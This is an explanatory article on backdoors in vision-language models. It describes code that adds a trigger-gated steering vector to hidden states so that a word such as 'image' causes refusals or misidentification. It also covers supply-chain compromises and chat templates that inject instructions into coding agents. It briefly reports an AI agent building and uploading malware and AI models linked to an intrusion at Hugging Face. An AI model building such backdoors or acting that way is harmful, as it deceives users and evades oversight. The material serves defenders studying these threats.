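# Backdoors in vision-language model supply chains through representation steering

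## What a downloaded vision-language model contains and where a backdoor can be

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that relates images and text. Some answer questions about a photograph, and others match pictures to a search phrase. The text encoders that guide image generators belong to the same family. Training a vision-language model takes huge amounts of data and computing power, so most organisations that use one download a model that somebody else has trained, often from a public repository such as Hugging Face. A model's supply chain consists of the people who train it, anyone who repackages it, and the people who run it.

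A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that stays inactive until a particular input feature, the trigger, appears. Most research on backdoors has dealt with the numbers that a model learns in training, but a download can also include code. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a small addition to this code can change a model's behaviour whenever a chosen word appears in the user's text. The added code changes the model's internal state after it receives the question and before it produces the answer. On all other input, the altered model computes exactly what the original would.

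### From a picture and a question to an answer

Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5, a well-known open model, a photograph of a street and asks what colour the car is. First, the image encoder, a neural network, turns the picture into lists of numbers. LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model. The encoder takes a picture of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 24 rows of 24 squares, or 576 in total, each 14 by 14 pixels. For each square it produces a list of 1,024 numbers, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024).

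The language model cannot use these lists directly because its own lists, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), have a different length. A small network called the projector converts the image lists to that length, which is 5,120 numbers in one of the larger versions of LLaVA-1.5. The projector in the original LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), also gives the image features the same dimensions as the model's word representations. The language model then processes the picture as 576 extra tokens alongside the question.

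The picture and the question then go through the language model's layers together. Each layer is a stage of computation that takes the list of numbers for each token, mixes in information from other tokens, and passes on an updated list. The smaller, seven-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5 has 24 layers in its image encoder and 32 in its language model, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The list of numbers that represents the input at a given layer is called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the end of the text into a score for every token that could come next, selects one (such as "red"), adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

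In LLaVA, the later layers get information about the picture and the question only from the hidden states that earlier layers compute, so anyone who alters a hidden state partway through the model can change the answer without changing either input.

Ordinary vision-language models can contain code that adds something to a hidden state, so such code is not suspicious in itself. Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team, takes image features from three depths of its image encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers (Qwen, 2025). *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers nine released models that feed in image features at several layers and finds three independent methods among them. A reviewer who finds code that adds to a hidden state still has to work out what it adds and when.

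Some vision-language models produce encodings rather than written answers. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to place a picture and a fitting caption close together in a shared space of numbers. An image search built on CLIP encodes the user's phrase and ranks stored pictures by how close their encodings are to it. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX also use a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers that guide the generator. The generator receives the prompt only in this form, so shifting the encoder's output changes the picture it draws, just as it changes the ranking in an image search.

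The text encoder is often a separate part. An example in Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* loads an image generator's text encoder from a different folder than the network that produces the image. One encoder can therefore be used in several products, and Briglia and colleagues treat this reuse as a main reason for concern.

### What comes in the package

People use "the model" to mean different things. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the widely used Transformers software library, distinguishes the architecture, or the model's skeleton, from the checkpoint, a set of weights for that skeleton. The library first builds the skeleton from code and settings, with random numbers as placeholder weights, and then replaces them with the downloaded weights. The model package is everything a publisher distributes together for building and loading the model.

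| Part | What it holds | Data or code |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Data in the safetensors format; older pickle files can run code while loading |
| Model definition | The operations to apply to the input, and their order | Code that runs on every input |
| Configuration | Settings such as the number of layers | Data that the model definition reads |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and the rules for splitting text into tokens | Mostly data |
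| Chat template | The pattern that turns a conversation into one stretch of input text | A program, though it looks like a setting |
| Exported computation graph (in some packages) | A fixed list of operations that runs without the original code | A data file with the role of code |

The chat template is the easiest of these to misjudge. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that it often sits among the configuration files but runs at every call to the model.

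Packages differ widely in how much code they include. Qwen's package for Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small member of the family, has twelve files. The weights take up 4.26 of its 4.27 gigabytes, and the rest is settings, vocabulary, documentation and a chat template. It contains no Python code because the model definition comes with the Transformers library that the user has already installed. The package for DeepSeek-OCR, a text-reading model from the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek, has 6.67 gigabytes of weights and five Python files totalling about 180 kilobytes. Those files determine how the model uses the rest of the package. To load the package through Transformers, the user has to turn on `trust_remote_code`, which lets the publisher's code run. The setting is off by default, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* reserves it for repositories that the user trusts and whose code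 the user has read.

Code in a package can do harm in two ways, which users easily confuse. The first is ordinary malware. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading a pickle file, long the default format for weights in the PyTorch library, can run arbitrary commands on the user's machine. The newer safetensors format prevents this because a file holds only a short header and raw numbers, none of it executable, as PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains. The second is a model definition that computes something the user did not ask for. This takes only addition and multiplication, which every legitimate model definition uses, and requires no forbidden commands or access to the user's files. A package with safe weight files can therefore still have a backdoor in its code.

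### Where a backdoor can be

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor as hidden, unauthorised functionality that an attacker can activate with a trigger, which is a special change to the input. Let *f* be the clean model and *g* the backdoored one. On an ordinary input *x*, *g(x)* equals or nearly equals *f(x)*. When *x* contains the trigger, *g(x)* is the output the attacker wants. The trigger might be a sticker in the scene for an image, or a word or single character for text.

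*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) sorts backdoors by whether the attacker plants them in the training data, the weights or the architecture. The location determines what the attacker must control beforehand and what the user can remove by further training. In the table below, fine-tuning means training a downloaded model further on new examples.

| Location | What the attacker must control | After fine-tuning | After training from scratch on clean data |
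|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the examples that the model learns from | Weaker, sometimes still active | Gone |
| Weights | The training run or the finished weight file | Weaker or gone | Gone |
| Architecture | The model definition or the exported graph | Still active | Can still be active if the user keeps the same definition |

Poisoned data affects the model through the weights it learns in training, so the first two rows describe two ways to create a weight backdoor. An architectural backdoor is in the model's operations.

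*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) made backdoors a concern for neural networks. It considered a user who hires an outside company to train a network, which gives the company a chance to poison the training data. The researchers added marked pictures with wrong labels to the training set of a network that reads handwritten digits. On clean pictures, the network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network. When one particular pixel in the corner was bright, it gave the attacker's chosen digit more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A second network, trained to recognise US traffic signs, labelled more than 90 per cent of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per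 cent confidence.

Gu and colleagues then retrained the last layers of a backdoored US network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a user with a new task might do. The retrained network scored 74.9 per cent on clean pictures and 61.6 per cent on pictures with the trigger. A network without a backdoor that went through the same steps scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent. Part of the backdoor had survived. The retraining had not changed the earlier layers, where some units responded only to the trigger.

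The paper also outlines a simpler design, in which a separate small network detects the trigger and overrides the main network's output. Gu and colleagues did not pursue it because in their scenario the user specifies the architecture and the attacker returns only weights. That restriction often doesn't apply to downloaded models, since the publisher may supply both the architecture and the weights.

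*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor whose trigger detector is built into the architecture and uses no learned weights. An extra connection runs from the input picture to a layer deep inside an image classifier. Along this connection, fixed arithmetic measures how much bright and how much dark there is in each small patch and multiplies the two results. The product is small unless a patch contains both, as a checkerboard does. When a checkerboard is present, the detector adds large numbers to the layer's output, which overwhelm what the network has computed.

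On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the classifier with the architectural backdoor was right 80.2 per cent of the time without the checkerboard and 10.0 per cent with it, which is what guessing would give. These figures come from the most effective of 50 training runs. A network poisoned in the style of BadNets had similar results (81.2 and 10.1 per cent). Fine-tuning on a new set of traffic signs gradually removed the poisoned backdoor but left the architectural one in place. In the hardest test, the user threw out all the supplied weights and trained the same architecture from scratch to recognise faces. This removed the poisoned backdoor, but with the architectural one the checkerboard still cut accuracy to the level of chance, about an eighth of what it was without the trigger. The network had also lost some accuracy on clean pictures.

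This first design was untargeted, meaning that the attacker could make the classifier wrong but could not choose which wrong answer it gave. An attacker who does not know the user's final weights cannot predict how a disturbance in the middle of the network will affect the output. In the published version of the paper, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) report a variant that connects the detector to a single output. It produced the chosen class every time, even after training from scratch, but they note that this kind of output layer is much easier to spot. According to Langford and colleagues, the original design also fired only some of the time, and training could disable it. If the detector responds to ordinary pictures too often, training can adjust the weights to compute the same disturbance and subtract it. Langford and colleagues later built detectors for any pattern the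 attacker chooses, which always respond in the same way and need no learned weights.

Hardly any user trains a vision-language model from scratch, so it matters less whether a backdoor could survive such training. If the user runs the supplied weights, the attacker can study them beforehand and learn how a given change to a hidden state will affect the answer. Bober-Irizar and colleagues had to work without this knowledge, but the steering vector that Briglia and colleagues add to a hidden state depends on it.

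### What the downloading team has to go on

A team that wants to use such a model must decide whether to accept it based on the package and a benchmark score, in limited time. The team did not train the model, usually does not have the training data, and could not afford to repeat the training. In 2017, Gu and colleagues described the usual acceptance rule, in which the user sets a target accuracy and accepts the model if it reaches that target on held-out test data. The defender in the study by Briglia and colleagues does a little more, using standard benchmarks, measurements on the task at hand and a routine inspection of the repository.

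A benchmark score is good evidence that a model is competent, but almost no evidence that it lacks a backdoor that changes its output only when a trigger is present. If no benchmark question contains the trigger, the backdoored model gives the same answers as the clean one and gets the same score. Adding more questions helps only if one of them happens to include the trigger, and the attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary text almost never contains.

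The team could refuse any package that includes its own code. That would keep out a backdoor in the supplied Python files, but it would also exclude DeepSeek-OCR and every other model that loads the same way. It would still leave the weights, the chat template and any exported graph unexamined.

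## How a compromised model reaches its users

Before testing the model, the team can list where each file came from and which code will run when the model loads. This requires no knowledge of neural networks. For Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, the list consists of Qwen's repository and the Transformers library, which most users install from the Python Package Index (PyPI). For DeepSeek-OCR, it also includes the publisher's own Python files. In both cases, the list should include the packages that Transformers depends on, since their code can run too.

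An unknown source is a reason not to use a file, but a file from a known source may still be harmful. Attackers can imitate a publisher or steal the passwords it uses to release software, and they did both in 2026.

### Through a model hub or a software package

Briglia and colleagues describe two ways for an altered model definition to reach a user. One is through a model hub such as Hugging Face. The attacker uploads what looks like an ordinary model, with the backdoor in its Python files. When the user loads it with `trust_remote_code` turned on, the Transformers library builds the model from those files, and the backdoor becomes part of the model's normal computation. The loading command is the same as for any legitimate model with its own code. Briglia and colleagues demonstrated this with a backdoored copy of LLaVA-1.5, which they kept in a private repository and never released.

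The other way is through an ordinary software package. A developer might install what looks like a faster version of Qwen3-VL from the code-hosting site GitHub, or a wrapper that makes the model compatible with other software. Installation adds the altered model definition to the computer's Python packages, where programs that later load the model can pick it up. A developer may also install the package without choosing it, because an installer fetches everything on a project's list of dependencies. Briglia and colleagues consider this route realistic because developers commonly use and trust third-party modifications of vision-language models.

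The `trust_remote_code` setting does not protect against an altered package, because it controls code that arrives with a model and the package is already installed. A user could leave the setting off, download genuine weights from Qwen and still run them through an altered model definition. Users therefore need to check the origin of their installed software as well as that of the model repository.

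### Why the request for permission is a weak warning

Well-known publishers also ask users to turn on `trust_remote_code`, so the request alone is not a good reason to reject a model. Briglia and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision-instruct, Salesforce's codet5p-16b, MiniCPM-V-2_6, Falcon-40b and InternVL3 as examples. The request is especially common among new models, because any model whose design is not yet part of the Transformers library has to include its own code.

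A request to run a repository's code is a weak warning sign because it also appears with many legitimate models. A user who has approved it ten times for such models has little reason to hesitate the eleventh time. Its absence is not very reassuring either, since a backdoor can also be in the weights or in an installed package. The request does show that the repository contains code that somebody should read before it runs.

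A user's permission to run a repository's code can also cover changes the user has not read. The publisher can change the repository at any time, and the Hugging Face libraries fetch the latest version by default. A user who reads the code on Monday and loads the model on Friday may run different code. The user can prevent this by pinning the revision, which means naming one exact version of the repository to load.

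*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes a flaw in Transformers that can let a publisher swap in new code during loading, after the user has already given permission. The library reads the configuration before it fetches the code, and some loading procedures look up the latest version again between these steps. If the publisher changes the code at that moment, the new version can run, although the library prints a warning about the changed file. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

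### Flaws that let code run without permission

In 2026, security researchers also reported several flaws that let a publisher's code run without the user's permission. Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, found some of them in Diffusers, Hugging Face's image-generation library, which users download about seven million times a month. Diffusers checked whether a repository contained custom code separately from locating and loading that code, so certain repositories could pass the check and still have their code loaded. Exploiting one flaw required the publisher to change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two downloads, but others could be exploited every time.

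Zafran reported its findings to Hugging Face on 19 March. Version 0.38.0, released on 30 April, moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. The flaws have three entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, two rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity and one rated 7.5.

According to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, a flaw in Transformers let one entry in a model's configuration file make the library download and run code from another repository, even with `trust_remote_code` off. Users tend to regard this file as harmless data. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on computers with the optional `kernels` package installed. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026.

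The vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads in the 27 weeks before the fix. That number greatly overstates the exposure, because many downloads were repeat installations by automated systems, and the flaw had no effect without `kernels`, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. An attack also required the user to load a malicious model. But Pluto Security says `kernels` is most common on the machines attackers would most like to reach, the GPU servers where companies run their models. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 per cent of weekly downloads.

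OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a flaw in how Transformers 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. The downloaded configuration could override the user's refusal to run remote code.

An attacker could have used any of these flaws to steal passwords. Code that runs during loading can also change the model definition, which could introduce a backdoor. Anyone who relied on `trust_remote_code` being off should therefore check which library versions were installed when the model was first loaded, as well as which ones are installed now.

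### When the trusted source is compromised

LiteLLM is a Python package that programs use to send requests to many language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions contained a program that collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to a server outside the company's control. Briglia and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that attackers can compromise trusted AI software and reach the people who reuse it.

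In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain that they believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy without specifying an exact version, and so picked up a compromised one. The scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of the release process, where it could read the passwords for publishing new versions. The attackers used those passwords to upload their files directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code on GitHub remained clean, so users could not have detected the attack by reading it.

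PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. The first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's own figure is shorter, about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible because LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, which would come to only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes.

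PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations did not specify a version and so took the newest. Some of the people affected had LiteLLM only because another package they used had installed it. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and its dependencies, were not affected because the image specifies exact versions. PyPI advises developers to keep a lock file, which records the exact version and a digital fingerprint of every package, and to wait a few days, for example three, before installing new releases.

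LiteLLM passes requests to models and does not define how they compute, so this was not an architectural backdoor. But the same kind of theft from a project that publishes model definitions would deliver altered code under a trusted name to everyone who installs the newest version.

A compromised hub would put even more users at risk, since an intruder might change many publishers' files at once. In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and stole credentials. The company said it had no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or its wider software supply chain, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Zaban and Shani report that OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it had been evaluating with reduced safeguards.

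### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Some attackers only imitate a trusted publisher. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model almost word for word. Its instructions were to run a file that, on Windows, installed a program for stealing browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

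HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns. Popularity on the hub is therefore poor evidence of where a model came from, and a link from the publisher's own website is better evidence. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that contained nearly the same malicious file. Several were named after well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

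On 24 November, an attacker published a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned that relied on users' permission to run the publisher's code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a report on the model by the security company JFrog. The `auto_map` entry in the model's configuration file directed Transformers to the attacker's Python files. If a user loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` on, the library would have run a credential-stealing program before reading any weights. Legitimate models with their own code also use `auto_map`, so a reviewer can check that entry to see which files will run.

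JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model. The agent tested it on its own machine and so published its own passwords. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second malicious model, this time without weight files, and Hugging Face did not flag it. By the end of the day, Hugging Face had shut down the account's 13 repositories, and JFrog knew of no real victims.

The broadest search took place two days later. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes this scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, published by the security project Malspark. The scan found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Düzgün acknowledges that, despite the title, this is not a count of victims, because one person can download a model several times and not everyone who downloads a model runs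 it.

All five were in GGUF, a file format for running language models locally, which stores the chat template in the same file as the weights. Two of them, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, had a program for remotely controlling a Windows computer attached to the end of the file, a part never read by the software that runs the model. On 26 November, their publisher changed the chat templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would start the hidden program. Copies downloaded before that date contain the program but not the changed template, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

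The other three models targeted coding agents, which are AI systems that can run commands on a computer. When the user's message contained the phrase "What is", the chat template added a hidden instruction to download and run a program. Ordinary questions would have triggered it frequently.

The figure of five models out of more than three million does not measure how common malicious models are, because Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files. It was not built to find a few lines of arithmetic in a Python model definition or a backdoor in the weights.

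### Malware and backdoors in the model

Nearly all of these incidents involved malware, which acts on the computer. A backdoor like the one Briglia and colleagues built changes only the model's answers. For example, it might make the model refuse a harmless question while the computer works normally and no data leaves it. An attacker can put malware and a backdoor in the same package, but they require different precautions.

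| Precaution | Effect on malware | Effect on a backdoor in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on an isolated machine, with no internet access or stored passwords | Leaves little to steal and no way to send it out | None: the trigger still changes the answer |
| Watching for unexpected files and network traffic | Can reveal it | None: there is no such activity to notice |
| Waiting some days before installing a new release | Helps if other users report the problem in time | Helps only if somebody finds the altered code or notices the wrong answers |
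| Pinning an exact version | Keeps out later changes, but not malware already present | Keeps out later changes, but not a backdoor already present |

Isolating the machine that runs a model works against malware because malware needs something outside the model, such as a password file or a connection to the attacker's server. Isolation does not stop a backdoor in the model, which needs only the user's text and the model's weights. Both must be on the machine for the model to run, and the model's answer must leave the machine for anyone to use it.

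LiteLLM's advice to affected users lists one suspicious file name and two internet addresses that the malware might contact. A model that gives wrong answers after a trigger would leave no comparable trace for investigators to find, and its users might blame the errors on the ordinary unreliability of AI.

The models that targeted coding agents do not fit neatly into either group. Their chat templates changed what the model was told to do, as a backdoor might, but the purpose was to get malware onto the computer. Isolation would limit the damage an agent could do to that computer, but the model would still receive the hidden instruction. A team that connects a model to other systems should therefore consider what a wrong answer could cause those systems to do, even when the machine running the model is well protected.

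As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a steering backdoor in a model in circulation. The closest known cases are three models for coding agents in which a phrase activated hidden behaviour. Those backdoors added text to the model's input and did not modify its hidden states directly.

Steering backdoors may in fact be rare, since changing a model's answers benefits only someone with a particular interest in those answers, whereas almost any criminal can use stolen passwords. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of rarity, because the known scans checked for malware and suspicious templates, neither of which a steering backdoor needs.

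## How a trigger word shifts the model's internal state

The backdoor that Briglia and colleagues built combines a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, with a gate that tests whether the user's text contains the trigger. When the gate finds the trigger, the model adds the steering vector to its hidden state at one layer, and the remaining layers work from the altered state. The gate follows an earlier design by Langford and colleagues, and steering vectors were already a common tool for studying and controlling language models.

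### How steering works

To make a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on two sets of inputs that differ in one respect, such as requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. At a chosen layer, the researcher averages the hidden states for each set and subtracts one average from the other. Features that vary within both sets, such as the topic, tend to cancel out. The researcher then multiplies the difference by a number, the strength:

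*steering vector = strength × (mean state of set A − mean state of set B)*

This method is called difference of means. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers instead of thousands. Two requests that the model refuses produce the states (3, 0) and (3, 2), which average (3, 1). Two requests that it answers produce (1, 0) and (1, 2), which average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and multiplying it by a strength of 1.5 gives the steering vector (3, 0). The second number, which might represent the topic, is zero because its average is the same in both groups.

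Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied difference of means to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction (a vector without its length) that controlled refusal. When they erased this direction from the hidden states, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) explains that a positive strength promotes refusal and a negative one promotes compliance.

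Briglia and colleagues made their vectors in the same way, from a few dozen examples per set. For the refusal vector, set A contained harmful requests that the model refused and set B contained ordinary instructions. For image generators, they had ChatGPT write pairs of captions that differed only in the concept they wanted to introduce, such as violence. They needed no data from the people who would later use the model.

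### When steering fails

Steering often works well on average, but its effect on a single input is hard to predict. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reviews evidence that the same vector can work on one input, do nothing to another and have the opposite effect on a third. Vectors can also lose their effect on prompts that differ from those used to create them, and strong steering can degrade the generated text.

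Braun tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality, and found two signs that a steering vector will be reliable. The first is that the difference between the two hidden states points in much the same direction for every pair of examples. The second is that the two sets of hidden states overlap little along the steering direction. According to Braun, steering is unreliable for some behaviours because adding a vector moves every hidden state along the same straight line, and those behaviours do not correspond to any single line.

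*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failed steering attempts by cause. The most common cause, behind 30 to 90 per cent of failures depending on the model family, was that the hidden state pointed away from the target concept before steering began. The paper interprets this as a knowledge gap, meaning that the model does not represent the concept for that prompt. In another 10 to 27 per cent of failures, the model was so sensitive to small changes that steering had almost no useful effect.

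*Beyond a Single Direction* reports that chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, disrupts simple steering of refusal. The two question-answering models in the study by Briglia and colleagues answer without such steps, so the study's results may not apply to models that reason at length.

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal, and by Zhao and colleagues, who found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. A defender who blocks a known refusal direction may therefore leave others that an attacker could use, and the attacker needs only one.

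Unreliable steering is generally a bigger problem for developers than for attackers, because a developer has to control whichever behaviour the product requires, while an attacker can choose among many behaviours and test each vector before publishing the package.

### How the gate makes steering a backdoor

A steering vector that was always active would change the model's answers to ordinary questions, and a benchmark would probably reveal it. The gate restricts the change to inputs that contain the trigger:

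*new state = old state + gate × steering vector*

The gate equals one when the trigger appears anywhere in the text, and zero otherwise. In the two-number example, suppose an ordinary question has the hidden state (1, 2). Without the trigger, the model adds 0 × (3, 0), and the state stays at (1, 2). With the trigger, it adds 1 × (3, 0), and the state becomes (4, 2). If the rest of the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 2, adding the trigger makes the model refuse a question it would otherwise answer.

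In a real model, the learned weights of the later layers have a similar effect to this explicit rule, and the push has to be strong enough to change the outcome. In the example, a strength of 0.4 would move the state only to (1.8, 2), and the model would still answer.

In the implementation by Briglia and colleagues, the gate outputs a tiny number instead of an exact zero when the trigger is absent. The number is small enough to be lost in rounding, so the answers to clean questions do not change.

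The gate responds to token identifiers, the numbers that the tokenizer assigns to words and pieces of words. It ignores meaning, so synonyms of the trigger word do not activate the backdoor. Any use of the trigger word does, even an innocent one. In the refusal experiments, the trigger was "image", a word anyone might type when asking about a picture. The picture has no effect on the gate.

The gate also lets an attacker exploit a known weakness of refusal steering. Adding a refusal vector to make a model safer often makes it refuse nearly everything. At one layer of Google's Gemma 3, steering made the model reject 96.4 per cent of safe requests, according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026). *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested plain vector addition on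 five models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. It raised the share of harmless requests that the models refused by an average of 94 percentage points. This makes plain addition nearly useless as a safety measure, but it suits an attacker who wants a service to stop answering, and the gate hides the effect from anyone who does not type the trigger.

### Why addition preserves the rest of the content

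A triggered answer can still fit most of the user's request. An image generator might draw the scene that the user described, with the same composition and style, but add violence to it. Briglia and colleagues attribute this to adding a vector to the hidden state rather than projecting the state onto a chosen direction, which would keep only the part that lies along that direction.

The table shows what three operations do to the state *h* = (1, 2), where *r* = (1, 0) is the unit-length refusal direction. The dot product *h·r* multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1.

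| Operation | Formula | Result | What the result loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of the steering vector *s* = (3, 0) | *h + s* | (4, 2) | Nothing: subtracting (3, 0) restores the original |
| Ablation, or erasing the direction | *h − (h·r)r* | (0, 2) | The first number |
| Projection onto the direction | *(h·r)r* | (1, 0) | The second number |

Suppose a street scene has the state (1, 2) and a beach scene has the state (1, 0), so they differ only in the second number. Projection turns both into (1, 0), so no later layer could distinguish them. Addition turns them into (4, 2) and (4, 0), which differ as much as before.

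Arditi and colleagues induced refusal by adding the refusal direction to the model's activations, and their ablation removes only the part of the activations along that direction. Briglia and colleagues inaccurately describe this method as a projection that discards everything outside the chosen direction. The steering in the two studies is therefore more alike than they suggest. Briglia and colleagues added the gate, placed it in the model definition and extended the method to models that handle images.

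Addition also preserves less in practice than the table implies, because language models such as Qwen3-VL rescale the hidden state between operations so that its numbers have a standard overall size. A common method divides each number by the root mean square, which is the square root of the average of the squared numbers. This turns (1, 2) into about (0.63, 1.26) and (4, 2) into about (1.26, 0.63). The trigger therefore halves the second number, which represents the scene. With a steering vector ten times as long, that number would shrink to about 0.09, and the later layers would receive little information about the scene.

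Experiments show a similar limit. When Briglia and colleagues increased the steering strength in LLaVA, its refusal rate on one set of questions rose to 98.7 per cent, then fell to 12.9 per cent at the highest setting. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", and very strong steering can garble the text so badly that no such phrase appears. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports a milder problem in vision-language models, in which steering the text part of the hidden state can dominate the result, so the model makes too little use of the picture.

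Fluent and relevant answers do not show that a model is clean, because an attacker who has tuned the strength of the shift can mostly avoid triggered answers that are garbled or ignore the picture. Such an answer would still be a reason to investigate.

### Why measuring with an image works better

The layers of a model such as LLaVA process picture and text together, so a question produces different hidden states with and without a picture. An attacker who measures the refusal direction on text alone is therefore measuring it under different conditions from those in which the backdoor will operate.

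Briglia and colleagues dealt with this by pairing every request in both sets with the same neutral image. They then compared the resulting vectors with text-only vectors at several strengths. The table gives the highest share of triggered questions that each model refused. FineVision is a broad collection of questions about images, and TextVQA contains questions about writing in photographs.

| Model | Questions | Vector from text alone | Vector measured with an image |
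|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | FineVision | 64.8% | 98.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | TextVQA | 92.3% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | FineVision | 98.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL | TextVQA | 99.1% | 100% |

The improvement from using a constant image implies that the image changes how the model represents the difference between the two sets of requests. If the image simply added the same numbers to every hidden state, those numbers would cancel when the attacker subtracted one average from the other, and both methods would give the same vector.

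*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the refusal direction from text with the shift that a harmless image causes. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.35 over 15 test conditions, which indicates partial overlap (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). According to the paper, both lie along the line between refusal and compliance, and adding an image pushes the model towards answering. A refusal vector then has to overcome this push. The push cannot fully explain the results for LLaVA, because a stronger text-only vector did not close the gap on FineVision. Its refusal rate peaked at 64.8 per cent and then declined.

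The gap was much smaller for Qwen3-VL, and other studies found that text-only vectors carry over to images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* reports that these vectors increase refusal of unsafe requests that include pictures. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes vectors derived only from a language model's text inputs that still influence its behaviour once it can process images. Measuring the vector with an image makes the backdoor more reliable, but an attacker may not need an image.

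For behaviour that depends on what the picture shows, Briglia and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the pictures. To make a model misidentify other cars as BMWs, for example, they asked about the brand in photographs of BMWs and of other cars, then subtracted the model's average hidden state for the other cars from its average for the BMWs. The resulting vector represents the effect of having a BMW in the picture. When the trigger appears with a photograph of a different car, the model adds this vector to its hidden state.

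### Whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning

Many users fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data. Briglia and colleagues correctly write that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the backdoor's gate unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, and the gate has none, like the detectors that Langford and colleagues built for image classifiers. Fine-tuning also does not change the gate's input, which is the identifiers that the tokenizer assigns to words. Replacing the tokenizer might disable the gate by accident, but few users do that.

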